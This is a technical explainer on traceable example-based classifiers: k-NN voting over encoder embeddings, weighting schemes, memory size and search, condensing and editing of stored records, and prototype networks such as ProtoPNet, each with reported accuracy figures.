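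*DINOv3* (2025) also compares k-NN with a linear classifier, using one encoder design and several sets of training images. The table combines the ImageNet accuracy results from both sources.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 recipe, trained on ImageNet | 82.2% | 83.4% | 1.2 |
| Masked autoencoder, large | 31.4% | 60.3% | 28.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, huge | 36.6% | 66.3% | 29.7 |
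| DINOv3, unfiltered web images | 80.1% | 84.8% | 4.7 |
| DINOv3, web images chosen for variety | 79.4% | 85.4% | 6.0 |
| DINOv3, web images resembling standard datasets | 84.0% | 86.7% | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, final mixture | 84.6% | 87.2% | 2.6 |

(The last four rows come from shortened training runs.)

A linear classifier can learn to ignore parts of the embedding, whereas a distance includes all of them. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and the second is the brightness of the background from 0 to 10. The query is a dog at (1, 5). A stored cat at (0, 5) is at distance 1, and a stored dog at (1, 8) is at distance 3, so the nearest neighbour is the cat. A linear classifier would give brightness a coefficient of zero and classify the query correctly.

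A masked autoencoder has to keep details such as brightness in order to reconstruct the image. This is probably why its embeddings work so badly for k-NN even though they contain much of the class information.

A change in training can also make an encoder better for one method and worse for the other. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues started with a shallow network and added layers during training. One version raised the huge masked autoencoder's linear accuracy from 66.3% to 68.1% but lowered its k-NN accuracy from 36.6% to 34.6%. In the DINOv3 comparison, choosing web images for variety had the same mixed effect. Anyone choosing an encoder for a traceable classifier should therefore look at its k-NN score rather than its linear score.

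k-NN scores have been rising. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, list k-NN accuracies on ImageNet of 86.4% for the largest SigLIP2 encoder they tested and 86.6% for their own C-RADIOv4-H. Both are slightly above the 86.3% of the linear classifier on DinoV2. Better encoders have made up for the accuracy that k-NN lost relative to that classifier on DinoV2, though a linear classifier on the new encoders might do better still.

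A larger encoder does not always score higher. The DINOv3 encoder with 6.7 billion parameters scored 85.4%, while a version with 841 million scored 85.8%.

### Why more votes can give worse answers

Geirhos and colleagues found that when neighbours vote equally, adding more of them beyond a certain point lowers accuracy as well as lengthening the explanation. With DinoV2, the single nearest neighbour has the correct label 81.1% of the time. An equal vote among 10 neighbours raises accuracy to 83.2%, but with 100 neighbours it falls to 81.4%.

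The reason is that distant neighbours are less reliable. The researchers measured how often the neighbour at each position has the correct label, and found that this rate falls steadily from the nearest neighbour to the hundredth. Distant neighbours still carry some information, but when every vote counts equally, they can outvote the near ones.

Suppose a photograph shows a malamute, a dog that looks much like a husky. Of the 10 nearest photographs, 7 are malamutes and 3 are huskies. Of the next 90, 40 are malamutes and 50 are huskies. If each photograph gets one vote, the nearest 10 give the right answer, but all 100 together give "husky" by 53 to 47.

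Geirhos and colleagues' remedy is to weight each neighbour by its position in the list:

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{2 + \text{rank}_i}$$

If the nearest neighbour has rank 0, the weights start at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the hundredth neighbour gets 1/101. The 10 nearest photographs then have 48% of the total weight instead of 10%. If each breed's photographs are spread evenly within the two groups, "malamute" wins with 57% of the vote.

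They compared this with an equal vote and two rules based on distance:

| Neighbours | Equal vote | Distance | Softmax | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.2% | 83.3% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 20 | 82.9% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| 50 | 82.1% | 82.2% | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| 100 | 81.4% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 83.3% |

The distance rule gives each neighbour a weight of e^(−d), where d is its cosine distance from the query. It hardly improves on the equal vote because these weights vary so little. A neighbour at distance 0.2 has a weight of 0.82, and one at 0.5 has a weight of 0.61. The softmax rule divides by 0.07 before taking the exponential, so the nearer of these two neighbours counts about 73 times as much as the other.

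Rank weights don't require choosing such a constant for each encoder, but they don't reflect how large the distances are, so the display should include them too.

Using fewer neighbours shortens the explanation and lowers accuracy only slightly. The best score in the table is 83.6%, with 20 neighbours and rank weights. Ten neighbours with equal votes come within 0.4 points of it, and a person can look through ten photographs and count their labels. Going down to one photograph lowers accuracy by another 2.1 points.

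### A language model that reads the neighbours

With the best of the five encoders Geirhos and colleagues examined, at least one of the 100 nearest photographs has the correct label for about 98% of queries. A better way of using those photographs could therefore give much higher accuracy than a vote.

The researchers gave the query and its 50 nearest labelled photographs to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that accepts images and text, and asked it to name the query's class. Gemini reached 88.5% accuracy, higher than either the vote or the linear classifier, but only 69.6% when given the query image without the neighbours.

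But the system no longer has an exact trace, because Gemini produces its answer through billions of internal calculations and the 50 labels have no vote weights. If 30 neighbours are malamutes and Gemini answers "husky", the list of neighbours does not show why. Gemini may have relied on a few especially similar photographs, or it may have classified the dog without using them. It could also name a class that none of the neighbours belongs to.

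The answer is still partly traceable. Deleting a record outside the 50 does not change Gemini's input, so it cannot change the answer. Deleting one of the 50 brings in the next-nearest photograph, and the only way to learn the effect is to run Gemini again. Prompting Gemini to explain its answer would not restore the trace, because the explanation would be post hoc.

The average scores are also a poor guide to any particular prediction. Gemini recognises more than two thirds of the images unaided, and in many of those cases the neighbours may have made no difference. A stronger model would recognise more images unaided and depend less on the neighbours, so the displayed records would explain less as accuracy rose.

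On the hardest test sets, even this combination was less accurate than the linear classifier. With the ImageNet memory, Gemini scored 68.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with the linear classifier's 71.3%, and 72.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 74.4%. On drawings it scored 72.5%, well above the linear classifier's 59.3%.

### Measuring the length of an explanation

When votes are unequal, the number of records in the trace is a poor measure of its length. A thousand records may have a non-zero weight while three of them determine the result. Miftachov and colleagues therefore use perplexity, which turns a list of vote weights into an effective number of records:

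$$\text{PPL}(w) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i} w_i \ln w_i\Big)$$

If k records have equal weights, the perplexity is exactly k. The more unequal the weights, the lower it is. These are the values for the example with six stored records at distances 1 to 6:

| Weights | Records in the trace | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, k = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Equal, k = 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/distance, k = 5 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Exponential of minus the squared distance | 6 | 1.2 |

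The last row has the longest trace but the lowest perplexity, because the nearest record has 95% of the vote. For rank weights on ImageNet, perplexity is about 15 with 20 neighbours and about 52 with 100.

A low perplexity does not guarantee that a short list covers most of the vote. Suppose one record has half the vote and 1,000 others share the rest equally. The perplexity is 63, but the 63 heaviest records have only 53% of the vote. A designer who shortens a display should therefore also state the displayed records' share of the vote.

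Miftachov and colleagues measured KernelICL's accuracy and perplexity on 55 two-class datasets. They express perplexity as a percentage of the training records, averaged over the datasets. The table's last column applies those averages to a dataset with 2,438 training records, the median size in the collection.

| Final step | Accuracy | Relative perplexity | Effective number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
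| Opaque network | 82.91% | – | – |
| Dot-product weights | 82.88% | 28.81% | about 700 |
| Gaussian weights | 82.87% | 28.63% | about 700 |
| k-NN, k chosen for accuracy | 82.79% | 11.89% | about 290 |
| k-NN, k = 5 | 81.28% | 0.28% | 5 |

KernelICL comes this close to the opaque network only when a very large number of records can vote on each prediction. Few people would read 290 patient records to check one diagnosis, let alone 700. Cutting the list to five records lowers accuracy by another 1.5 points.

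How much the 1.5-point loss in accuracy matters depends on the alternative. With five neighbours, KernelICL is about as accurate as XGBoost (80.99%) and CatBoost (81.47%), two popular methods based on large collections of decision trees, both at their default settings. On the diabetes records, its five-neighbour vote was right for 75.3% of 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% for ordinary k-NN with five neighbours.

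The strongest version of TabICL, the model that KernelICL builds on, reaches 83.33% accuracy by averaging its predictions over 32 rearranged versions of each table. Miftachov and colleagues left this averaging out of KernelICL to keep it interpretable. An average of 32 weighted votes would still be a weighted vote, but no single distance would account for the weights.

The experiments also covered settings between these points. When the perplexity is 100%, every record has the same weight, so every query gets the same prediction and accuracy is only about 70%. The Gaussian and dot-product versions do best when the perplexity is between 20% and 60% of the training records. Below 20%, Gaussian weights are more accurate than dot-product weights, and below 10%, the k-NN version is the most accurate of the three. The k-NN version is also about 5 percentage points more accurate than k-NN on the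 raw features at similar perplexity.

If users will read only a few records, a designer would do better to choose k-NN than to use Gaussian weights and show only the top of a long list. The designer can then measure the loss of accuracy in testing. Shortening the list instead would preserve accuracy but leave out some of the records behind the prediction.

### Dropping redundant neighbours

A list of neighbours can also be longer than necessary because some of them are nearly the same. *GraphNNK* (Bolević, Brajović and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that removes such repetition. Its encoder turns graphs, networks of points and connections, into embeddings. The researchers tested it on NCI1, a collection of chemical compounds with atoms as the points and bonds as the connections.

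For each query, the system retrieves the 50 nearest training graphs. It then looks for the combination of their embeddings that best reproduces the query's embedding, measured by a similarity function called a kernel. The weights in this combination cannot be negative:

$$\min_{\theta \ge 0} \Big\lVert \phi(q) - \sum_{i} \theta_i\, \phi(x_i) \Big\rVert^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j}$$

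Here φ is the representation that the kernel defines. A redundant neighbour gets a weight of zero, and the others vote with weights w_i.

Suppose two stored compounds have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the query. If their similarity to each other is 0.95, the second compound gets no vote, because it adds almost nothing to the first. If it is only 0.6, both vote, with weights of 62% and 38%.

The trace is shorter, but it no longer shows how many similar cases there are. Ten almost identical compounds with the same label may appear as one, and if someone deletes that one, another of the ten can take its place.

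On this one dataset, the choice of training snapshot for the encoder determined whether this traceable vote was more or less accurate than a linear final layer on the same embeddings. With the snapshot that did best on validation data, the vote was more accurate, by 82.7% to 77.9%. With the snapshot from the end of training, it was generally less accurate.

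## How large does the memory grow, and what is lost by shrinking it?

The encoder that Geirhos and colleagues used for their memory of photographs turns each image into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the embeddings of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs take about 5.2 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A billion embeddings would take about 4.1 terabytes.

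The photographs take up far more space than their embeddings. Nakata, Ng and colleagues, in *Revisiting a kNN-based Image Classification System with High-capacity Storage*, built a similar classifier at Kioxia, a maker of memory chips. Their embeddings and labels for ImageNet took up at most 5.3 gigabytes, while the photographs took up 152 gigabytes, or about 119 kilobytes each. At the same average size, a billion photographs would take up about 119 terabytes. The classifier needs the photographs only to show users the neighbours, so most of the storage is used for explaining predictions. Discarding the photographs wouldn't reduce accuracy, but users would then see only record numbers, labels and distances.

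### Searching the memory

The simplest search compares the query with every stored embedding. For ImageNet, this takes about 1.3 billion multiplications per query, which is little work for a modern graphics processor. Nakata and colleagues measured about 0.1 milliseconds per image when they processed queries in batches of 1,000. Computing the query's embedding took much longer, so the search added only 3.6% to the total time. At that rate, searching a billion records would take about 80 milliseconds per query, but their embeddings would not fit in one processor's memory.

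A k-d tree avoids most of the comparisons. It splits the records in half by the value of one feature, splits each half by another feature, and so on. The search goes to the query's region, finds the nearest record there, and then checks only the other regions that could contain a nearer one. It always finds the true neighbours, but it saves time only when there are few features. In tests by Cunningham and Delany, trees were faster than comparing everything on three datasets with 8 to 16 features, and slower on one with 23. An embedding of 1,024 numbers has far more features than any of these datasets.

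Very large memories therefore use approximate search, which may miss some neighbours. One method skips the check of other regions and searches several randomly built trees to compensate. Another, locality-sensitive hashing, stores records at addresses that similar records are likely to share. Similar records can still end up in different cells, so the method needs more than one set of addresses. In the Covid example, dropping the decimals separated the patient from a very similar one, but a second table that rounds to the nearest whole number would put both at (5, 6). The program measures exact distances only to records in any of the query's cells.

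### What a missed neighbour does to the trace

Approximate search usually loses little accuracy. Cunningham and Delany point out that a record close to the query, though not among the closest, probably has the right label too. They tested Annoy, a library that uses random trees, and found almost no loss of accuracy on any dataset but one. On that dataset, with more trees, Annoy matched the accuracy of exact search in about a quarter of the time.

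Search errors affect the trace more often than the prediction. Missing one of the nearest records has the same effect on a vote as deleting it, so a single miss can change the prediction. Even when the prediction stays the same, the next-nearest record replaces the missing one in the trace. If a search finds each true neighbour 95% of the time and misses are independent, it finds all ten nearest records for only about 60% of queries.

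Such a trace is still faithful, because it lists the records that voted. But it would be wrong to present them to a user as the ten most similar cases, because the search may have overlooked an obviously relevant one. Rebuilding the random trees can also change the trace, so an auditor who wants to reproduce a prediction needs the search index as well as the records.

### How accuracy grows with the memory

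Geirhos and colleagues measured how the error rate on ImageNet falls as the memory grows. With a single photograph per class, their large encoder was wrong 41% of the time. To go beyond ImageNet, they added photographs from JFT, a Google collection, up to about a billion in total. For a memory of N records, the error rate in percent roughly followed this curve for the large encoder:

$$\log_{10}(\text{error}) = 2.07 - 0.943\,\log_{10}(\log_{10} N)$$

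They fitted a similar curve for a small encoder. The two curves give these error rates:

| Records in memory | Small encoder (21 million parameters) | Large encoder (300 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 42% |
| 1 million | 29% | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% | 15% |

Adding records keeps reducing error, but with diminishing returns. For the large encoder, growing the memory from a thousand records to a million lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points, and growing it from a million to a billion lowers it by another 7. Label quality also matters. The ordinary ImageNet memory, with 1.28 million records, has an error rate of 16.4%, and the billion-record memory, though almost 800 times as large, improves on that by less than 2 points.

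The researchers ignored JFT's original labels and used labels from another neural network, a classifier with 22 billion parameters. This weakens the explanation of a prediction, because a user can see that a stored photograph labeled "husky" counted toward the prediction "husky", but not why the network gave the photograph that label.

A designer can also store fewer records by using a better encoder. On ImageNet photographs, the small encoder needed all 1.28 million records to match what the large one achieved with about 70,000. At 119 kilobytes each, 70,000 photographs take up about 8 gigabytes instead of 152. But that leaves about 70 photographs per class instead of 1,280, so a user is less likely to see a close match.

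### Adding classes

An ordinary network needs more training before it can recognise a new class, and training it only on the new examples tends to make it worse at the old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A stored-example classifier avoids it, because adding a class only requires computing the new records' embeddings and storing them with their labels.

Geirhos and colleagues added 64 classes to the memory from NINCO, a collection of photographs that belong to no ImageNet class. Accuracy on the new classes was 87.4%, and accuracy on the original 1,000 stayed at 83.6%. In another test, they stored 50 photographs of each of 9,999 plant and animal species, then gradually added photographs of one more species. Five to ten photographs considerably improved recognition of that species. Even with none, the system placed the new species in the right genus 35.2% of the time.

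Nakata and colleagues compared a memory of stored examples with five methods that retrain the network. The 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image collection arrived five at a time. Averaged over all the stages, accuracy was 67.9% for the memory and 43.9% for the best retraining method. The memory had an advantage because it kept every earlier training image, while the other methods kept some or none. But the same encoder reached 56.6% with no stored images, by matching each picture to the names of the classes, so retraining had lowered accuracy overall.

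Adding records can also change which stored examples an old query is traced to, since a new record may be nearer than one of the previous neighbours. A hospital that wants to reproduce an explanation from last year would need a copy of the memory as it was then.

### Condensing and editing

Many records in a large memory are redundant. In 1968 Peter Hart proposed condensing, which keeps only the records that a smaller memory gets wrong. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, describe the procedure:

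1. Put one training record into an empty memory.
2. Go through the other records and classify each by its single nearest neighbour in the memory. If the result is wrong, add the record to the memory.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.

The resulting memory classifies every training record correctly, unless two identical records have different labels. The IB2 algorithm of Aha and colleagues is similar but makes only one pass over the records, so it can process them as they arrive.

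Dennis Wilson's editing, from 1972, removes suspicious records instead of redundant ones:

1. For each training record, find its k nearest neighbours among the other records. The usual choice is k = 3.
2. Mark the record if the majority of these neighbours have a different label.
3. Delete all the marked records.

Suppose a memory holds the records of ten patients, each with one blood test result. Patient 3 is ill despite a low value, which could be a data entry error or an unusual form of the disease. The table shows which records each method keeps if it processes them in order.

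| Patient | Test value | Label | Condensing | IB2 | Editing | Editing, then condensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | healthy | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| 2 | 2.0 | healthy | kept | – | kept | – |
| 3 | 2.7 | ill | kept | kept | – | – |
| 4 | 3.5 | healthy | kept | kept | kept | – |
| 5 | 4.4 | healthy | – | – | kept | kept |
| 6 | 5.4 | healthy | kept | – | kept | kept |
| 7 | 6.3 | ill | kept | kept | kept | kept |
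| 8 | 7.4 | ill | – | – | kept | – |
| 9 | 8.1 | ill | – | – | kept | – |
| 10 | 9.3 | ill | – | – | kept | – |

Condensing starts with patient 1, whose record classifies patient 2 correctly but patient 3 wrongly, so patient 3 enters the memory. Patient 4 is healthy but is misclassified because the nearest stored record is patient 3's, so patient 4 enters too. Patient 7 is the last to enter on the first pass, and IB2 stops after that pass. On the second pass, patient 2's nearest neighbour is patient 3, and patient 6's is patient 7. Both predictions are wrong, so patients 2 and 6 enter as well. The third pass finds no errors.

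Patient 3 makes the condensed memory larger because patients 2 and 4 must then stay in it too. Otherwise, their nearest stored neighbour would be patient 3. Editing removes patient 3 because all three of that patient's neighbours are healthy. Condensing the other nine records then leaves four. Hart's method does not guarantee the smallest possible memory, and here patients 6 and 7 alone would classify all nine correctly.

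### How the displayed neighbours change

Suppose a new patient has a test value of 8.5. With the full memory and k = 1, the classifier predicts "ill" and shows patient 9, whose value is 8.1. With the condensed memory, it still predicts "ill" but shows patient 7, whose value is 6.3. Patient 7 is the least typical of the patients with high values, and a doctor might reasonably doubt that the new patient's case is comparable.

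The choice of patient 7 also depends partly on the order in which condensing processes the patients. Going from patient 10 down to patient 1 again keeps six records, but with patient 10 in place of patient 1. The new patient's nearest neighbour is then patient 10, at a distance of 9.3. Zubek and Kuncheva note that the size and contents of a condensed memory can depend on the order.

Condensing also makes a vote among several records meaningless. With k = 3, the condensed memory in the table would classify the new patient by patients 7, 6 and 4 and predict "healthy" by two votes to one, because condensing removed the other ill patients, who would have outvoted the healthy ones. The method's guarantee holds only for k = 1, so the trace always contains a single record.

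A designer might keep the discarded records on disk and still show the user patient 9's record. This explanation would be more convincing but unfaithful, because the record took no part in the prediction.

Editing can instead change the vote without changing the prediction. Suppose another patient has a test value of 2.6. With the full memory and k = 3, the neighbours are patients 3, 2 and 4, and the classifier predicts "healthy" by two votes to one. Editing removes patient 3, so the neighbours become patients 2, 4 and 1, who are all healthy. The vote is now unanimous, and the doctor no longer sees that somebody with almost the same value was recorded as ill. This is an improvement if patient 3's label is wrong, but if the label is correct, editing has hidden the one case that might have led the doctor to order another test.

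Neither condensing nor editing can reliably separate noisy records from real exceptions. Cunningham and Delany warn that condensing tends to keep noisy records as exceptions, and that editing can delete real exceptions that look like noise.

Researchers in case-based reasoning call this work case-base maintenance. They describe each case by its coverage, which is the set of cases it can classify correctly, and its reachability, which is the set of cases that can classify it correctly. One method, iterative case filtering, deletes a case if its reachability set is larger than its coverage set, which mostly removes cases far from the class boundary. Patient 3 has no near neighbour that could classify it correctly, so by this measure the record is irreplaceable. Iterative case filtering would still delete it, because the method begins with a form of Wilson's editing. Sending such records to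 an expert for review would be safer than deleting them automatically.

### A trial period for stored records

Aha and colleagues found that IB2 accumulates corrupted training points. In one test with 250 artificial training points, they replaced coordinates with random values 10% of the time. IB2 kept 76 points, 20 of which were corrupted. A corrupted point usually has a different label from its neighbours, so IB2 misclassifies it, and IB2 stores the points it misclassifies.

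Their IB3 algorithm tests stored records before using them in predictions. It stores misclassified records as IB2 does, then counts how often each one would correctly classify the training records that arrive near it. A stored record qualifies once its accuracy is significantly higher than its class's share of the training data. If its accuracy is significantly lower, IB3 deletes it. For example, 46% of one record's 53 classifications in a digit-recognition test were correct, while its class made up 12% of the data. With 90% confidence intervals, its accuracy could be as low as about 35% and the class's share as high as about 16%, so the record qualified.

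IB3 used only 25 of the 250 artificial points, none of them corrupted. These points also lay farther from the class boundary than IB2's, so the neighbours a user sees would be more typical. The table shows four of the real datasets that Aha and colleagues tested, all with k = 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all records | Accuracy, IB2 | Records kept, IB2 | Accuracy, IB3 | Records kept, IB3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
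| Party of US representatives, from their votes | 91.8% | 90.9% | 11.1% | 91.6% | 7.4% |
| Site of primary tumour | 34.7% | 32.9% | 71.3% | 38.6% | 16.4% |
| Heart disease, Cleveland | 75.7% | 71.4% | 30.4% | 78.0% | 7.7% |
| Heart disease, Hungary | 58.7% | 55.9% | 36.0% | 80.5% | 7.5% |

The Hungarian result, in which about 19 stored patients seem to predict much better than all 250, comes from a comparison with a single nearest neighbour, which is easily misled by noise. Wilson and Martinez (2000), in *Reduction Techniques for Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, tested the same collection with k = 3 and a different distance measure. The full memory reached 79.6% accuracy and IB3 79.2%. IB3 still saved a great deal of storage, but it was no longer more accurate than the full memory.

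In the tumour data, 11 of the 22 classes have fewer than ten patients each. IB3 rarely uses records from these small classes, which partly explains its improved accuracy, so average accuracy hides the loss. Aha and colleagues acknowledge that IB3 cannot distinguish noise from a genuine group with few examples. A doctor treating somebody with a rare tumour would therefore seldom see a comparable patient, although the original memory contained some.

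### How much accuracy the methods lose

Wilson and Martinez compared 15 reduction methods on 31 datasets. Their own method, DROP3, combines the two older ideas. It first applies Wilson's editing, then considers the remaining records one at a time, starting with those farthest from any record of another class. It deletes a record if, among the training records that have it as a neighbour, at least as many are classified correctly without it.

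| Method | Average accuracy | Records kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 82.1% | 100% |
| Condensing | 76.5% | 27% |
| IB2 | 76.6% | 27% |
| IB3 | 78.9% | 16% |
| DROP3 | 81.1% | 14% |

DROP3 removes six sevenths of the records and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The comparison may be unfair to condensing, because the experiments used k = 3 and Hart's guarantee requires k = 1. The datasets were also small tables, so the results do not show that a memory of a million photographs could shrink as much.

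Condensing is still useful where storage is extremely limited. *Tiny Machine Learning for Concept Drift* (2021) uses Hart's method to make a k-NN classifier small enough for very small devices. There is less reason to condense on a server with room for 5 gigabytes of embeddings, because condensing makes the neighbours worse.

### Down-weighting records with past errors

Removing bad records can also improve accuracy. Nakata and colleagues show a photograph of a partridge whose ten nearest neighbours split five to five between "partridge" and "ruffed grouse". The classifier chose "ruffed grouse", but those five labels were wrong. Without the mislabelled records, all ten neighbours were labelled "partridge". The researchers used a published revision of ImageNet's labels to remove about 132,500 training images, a tenth of the memory. Overall accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points, probably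 because correctly labelled neighbours had already outvoted most of the bad labels.

Geirhos and colleagues looked for harmful records without a revised set of labels. They classified every ImageNet training photograph using the rest of the memory and counted how often each stored photograph contributed to a wrong prediction. They then tried two remedies. Deleting the 26,257 photographs that had contributed to at least 128 errors, about 2% of the memory, raised accuracy from 83.6% to 83.7%. Keeping every photograph but reducing the vote weight of those with errors raised it to 84.1%. For a photograph with v errors, they multiplied the weight by

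$$\gamma = \frac{1.75}{1 + v} \quad \text{if } v \ge 1, \qquad \gamma = 1 \quad \text{if } v = 0$$

One error reduces the weight to 88% of its original value, ten errors to 16% and a hundred to about 2%. The formula doesn't count correct predictions, so a photograph that contributed to ten wrong predictions and a thousand right ones loses as much weight as one that was wrong all ten times it voted. IB3's test is fairer in this respect because it uses the proportion of correct results.

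Down-weighting keeps exceptions in the memory, where a user can still see them, but it makes the vote harder to follow. With rank weights, the nearest photograph starts with a weight of 1/2 and the second with 1/3. If the nearest has ten past errors and the second has none, their weights become 0.08 and 0.33, so the less similar photograph counts about four times as much. To explain this to a user, a display would have to show not only the photographs and their distances but also each photograph's error count, which comes from predictions about other images.

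## Is a learned prototype still a training example?

Condensing stores fewer examples, but they are still real training records. Prototype methods go further and represent all the training examples with a handful of points, so a person can look through every comparison behind a prediction. The source of these points determines whether the comparisons can be traced to training records. Some methods choose real training examples. Others learn new points and either draw them as pictures or replace each one with the nearest piece of a training image.

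### Real records as prototypes

*Natural Learning* (Fanaee-T, 2024) describes a method that keeps one training example per class and only a few of its features. From 1,545 cancer patients with 10,935 gene measurements each, it kept two patients, numbers 155 and 1008, and three genes. It classifies a new patient as a colon cancer case if the three values are closer to patient 155's than to patient 1008's. This rule was right for 98.05% of test patients, compared with about 81.5% for always giving the more common answer.

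The method finds its two records as follows:

1. For each training record, find the nearest record of the same class and the nearest record of the other class.
2. Keep only the features on which the same-class neighbour is the closer of the two.
3. Use these two neighbours and these features to classify the whole training set, and count the errors.
4. Keep the pair with the fewest errors, then repeat the search with only that pair's features, until no more features drop out.

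On 17 medical datasets, the method was on average 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than neural networks and random forests. It performs poorly on photographs because it compares raw pixels and has no encoder.

Such a prediction traces back fully to just two records, but they matter less than they seem to. In a simpler example, Fanaee-T separates two species of iris by comparing a flower's petal length with that of two stored flowers, 1.4 and 3.3 centimetres. This is the same as checking whether the petal is shorter than 2.35 centimetres. Stored flowers with petals of 1.5 and 3.2 centimetres would give identical predictions. The reason to trust the rule is that the boundary worked on the other training flowers, which the user doesn't see.

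A real record can also serve as a prototype without determining any prediction. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) groups records into clusters without using class labels. It describes each cluster by one actual record and the features that matter for it, which helps people understand the cluster. A separate classifier, such as a support vector machine, then learns to predict a record's class from its degree of membership in each cluster.

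### Learned points drawn as pictures

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) let training place the prototypes anywhere among the embeddings. A second network, the decoder, turns embeddings back into images, so it can draw each prototype. For the MNIST digits, the system learned 15 prototypes. It measures the query's distance to all 15 and scores each class by a sum of those distances, multiplied by learned weights. It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary network trained for comparison.

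For one handwritten 6, the three nearest prototypes all look like a 6, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. Other prototypes are harder to interpret. One looks like a 2, but a large distance from it counts heavily against 7 and 8 as well as 2. It resembles a 7 when its tail is hidden, and joining two of its ends would make it an 8.

Two training penalties keep the prototypes close to the data. One applies to prototypes that are far from every training example, and the other to training examples that are far from every prototype. Without the first penalty, the decoded pictures in a test with cars did not look like real images.

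Even with both penalties, a prototype need not match any training record. In the car experiment, where the task was to recognise the viewing angle, the images showed many models in different colours, but the decoder drew all 11 prototypes in the same average colour. Li and colleagues write that their model lets users "partially trace the path of classification". That description is fair, because a user can trace a prediction back to the prototypes but not to a particular person's handwriting or a particular car.

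### ProtoPNet: learned points moved onto training patches

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) dropped the decoder. Its network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of images and illustrates each prototype with a piece of a real training image. In Rudin and colleagues' example, the explanation is that a bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of stored clay-colored sparrows.

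The main test used photographs of 200 bird species. The encoder turns each photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of 49 embeddings, one for each region or "patch". Every species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in all. Training has three stages:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together. Besides reducing classification errors, it pulls at least one patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's own species and pushes all its patches away from other species' prototypes.
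2. The projection step replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from the training images of the same species.
3. With the encoder and prototypes fixed, the program adjusts the weights that connect prototypes to species. It pushes the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on ruling species out.

To classify a query, the network finds the best match for each prototype p_j among the query's 49 patches. It turns the distance into a similarity score, then adds up the scores for each species c with the learned weights:

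$$g_j(q) = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}, \qquad \text{score}_c(q) = \sum_j w_{cj}\, g_j(q)$$

Here z runs over the query's patches and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6. In one example, a woodpecker's head matched a red-bellied woodpecker prototype with a similarity of 6.5, and its wing matched another with a similarity of 4.4. If both weights are 1, these two matches add 10.9 to that species' score.

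With six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 3.5 percentage points below that of the same network without prototypes to 2.9 points above it. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets gave an accuracy of 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes to read.

Chen and colleagues also proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species has a large enough lead. With ten prototypes per species, this guarantee requires a lead of more than 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 points, which is more than the woodpecker's head and wing contribute together. When the lead is smaller, only testing can show whether projection did any harm.

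### One displayed patch, many training images

After projection, a prototype is the embedding of one training patch, so in a narrow sense it is a training example. But other images helped determine which patch that would be. Suppose each embedding is a single number, a species has one prototype, and its four training patches are at 1, 2, 5 and 8. If training minimises the average squared distance, it puts the prototype at 4, and projection moves it to 5. The user sees the record at 5. Without the record at 8, which the user never sees, training would put the prototype at 2.67 and projection would move it to 2. The user would then see the record at 2 instead, even though the record at 5 would still be in the training set.

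The weights in the final sum also come from the whole training set. These weights determine how much a match counts, rather than the label of the displayed image. If someone corrects the wrong label on a displayed bird, no prediction changes until the designer repeats the projection and the training that follows.

The clustering wrapper box that Su and colleagues tested on language models is the extreme case, because every prediction depends on two or three cluster centres, each an average. Removing one statement from a cluster of n moves the centre by 1/(n − 1) of the statement's distance from it, or about 0.02% for the cluster of 5,180 ToxiGen statements. A designer could display the statement nearest to the centre, but only as an illustration, since deleting it would hardly move the centre. ProtoPNet's projection avoids this particular problem because the displayed patch replaces the learned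 point.

Another weakness of ProtoPNet's display is that it shows the user rectangles of pixels, although the network compares embeddings. To draw a prototype, the program enlarges the 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training image and puts a box around the top 5% of values. The box is a reasonable guess at what the embedding represents, but an embedding in a deep layer can also depend on pixels outside the box.

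### Noise and compression

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches the network matches also look alike to people. They took a correctly classified bird and one of its best-matching prototypes, such as a head, and searched for faint noise that would make the prototype match some other part of the bird better. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the noise made the head prototype match the bird's stomach more strongly than it had originally matched the head.

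The researchers repeated this on 200 images, trying each image's five best-matching prototypes and counting a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with one encoder and 93.0% with another. Training the first network to resist such noise cut the success rate to 34.0% but lowered the network's accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3%.

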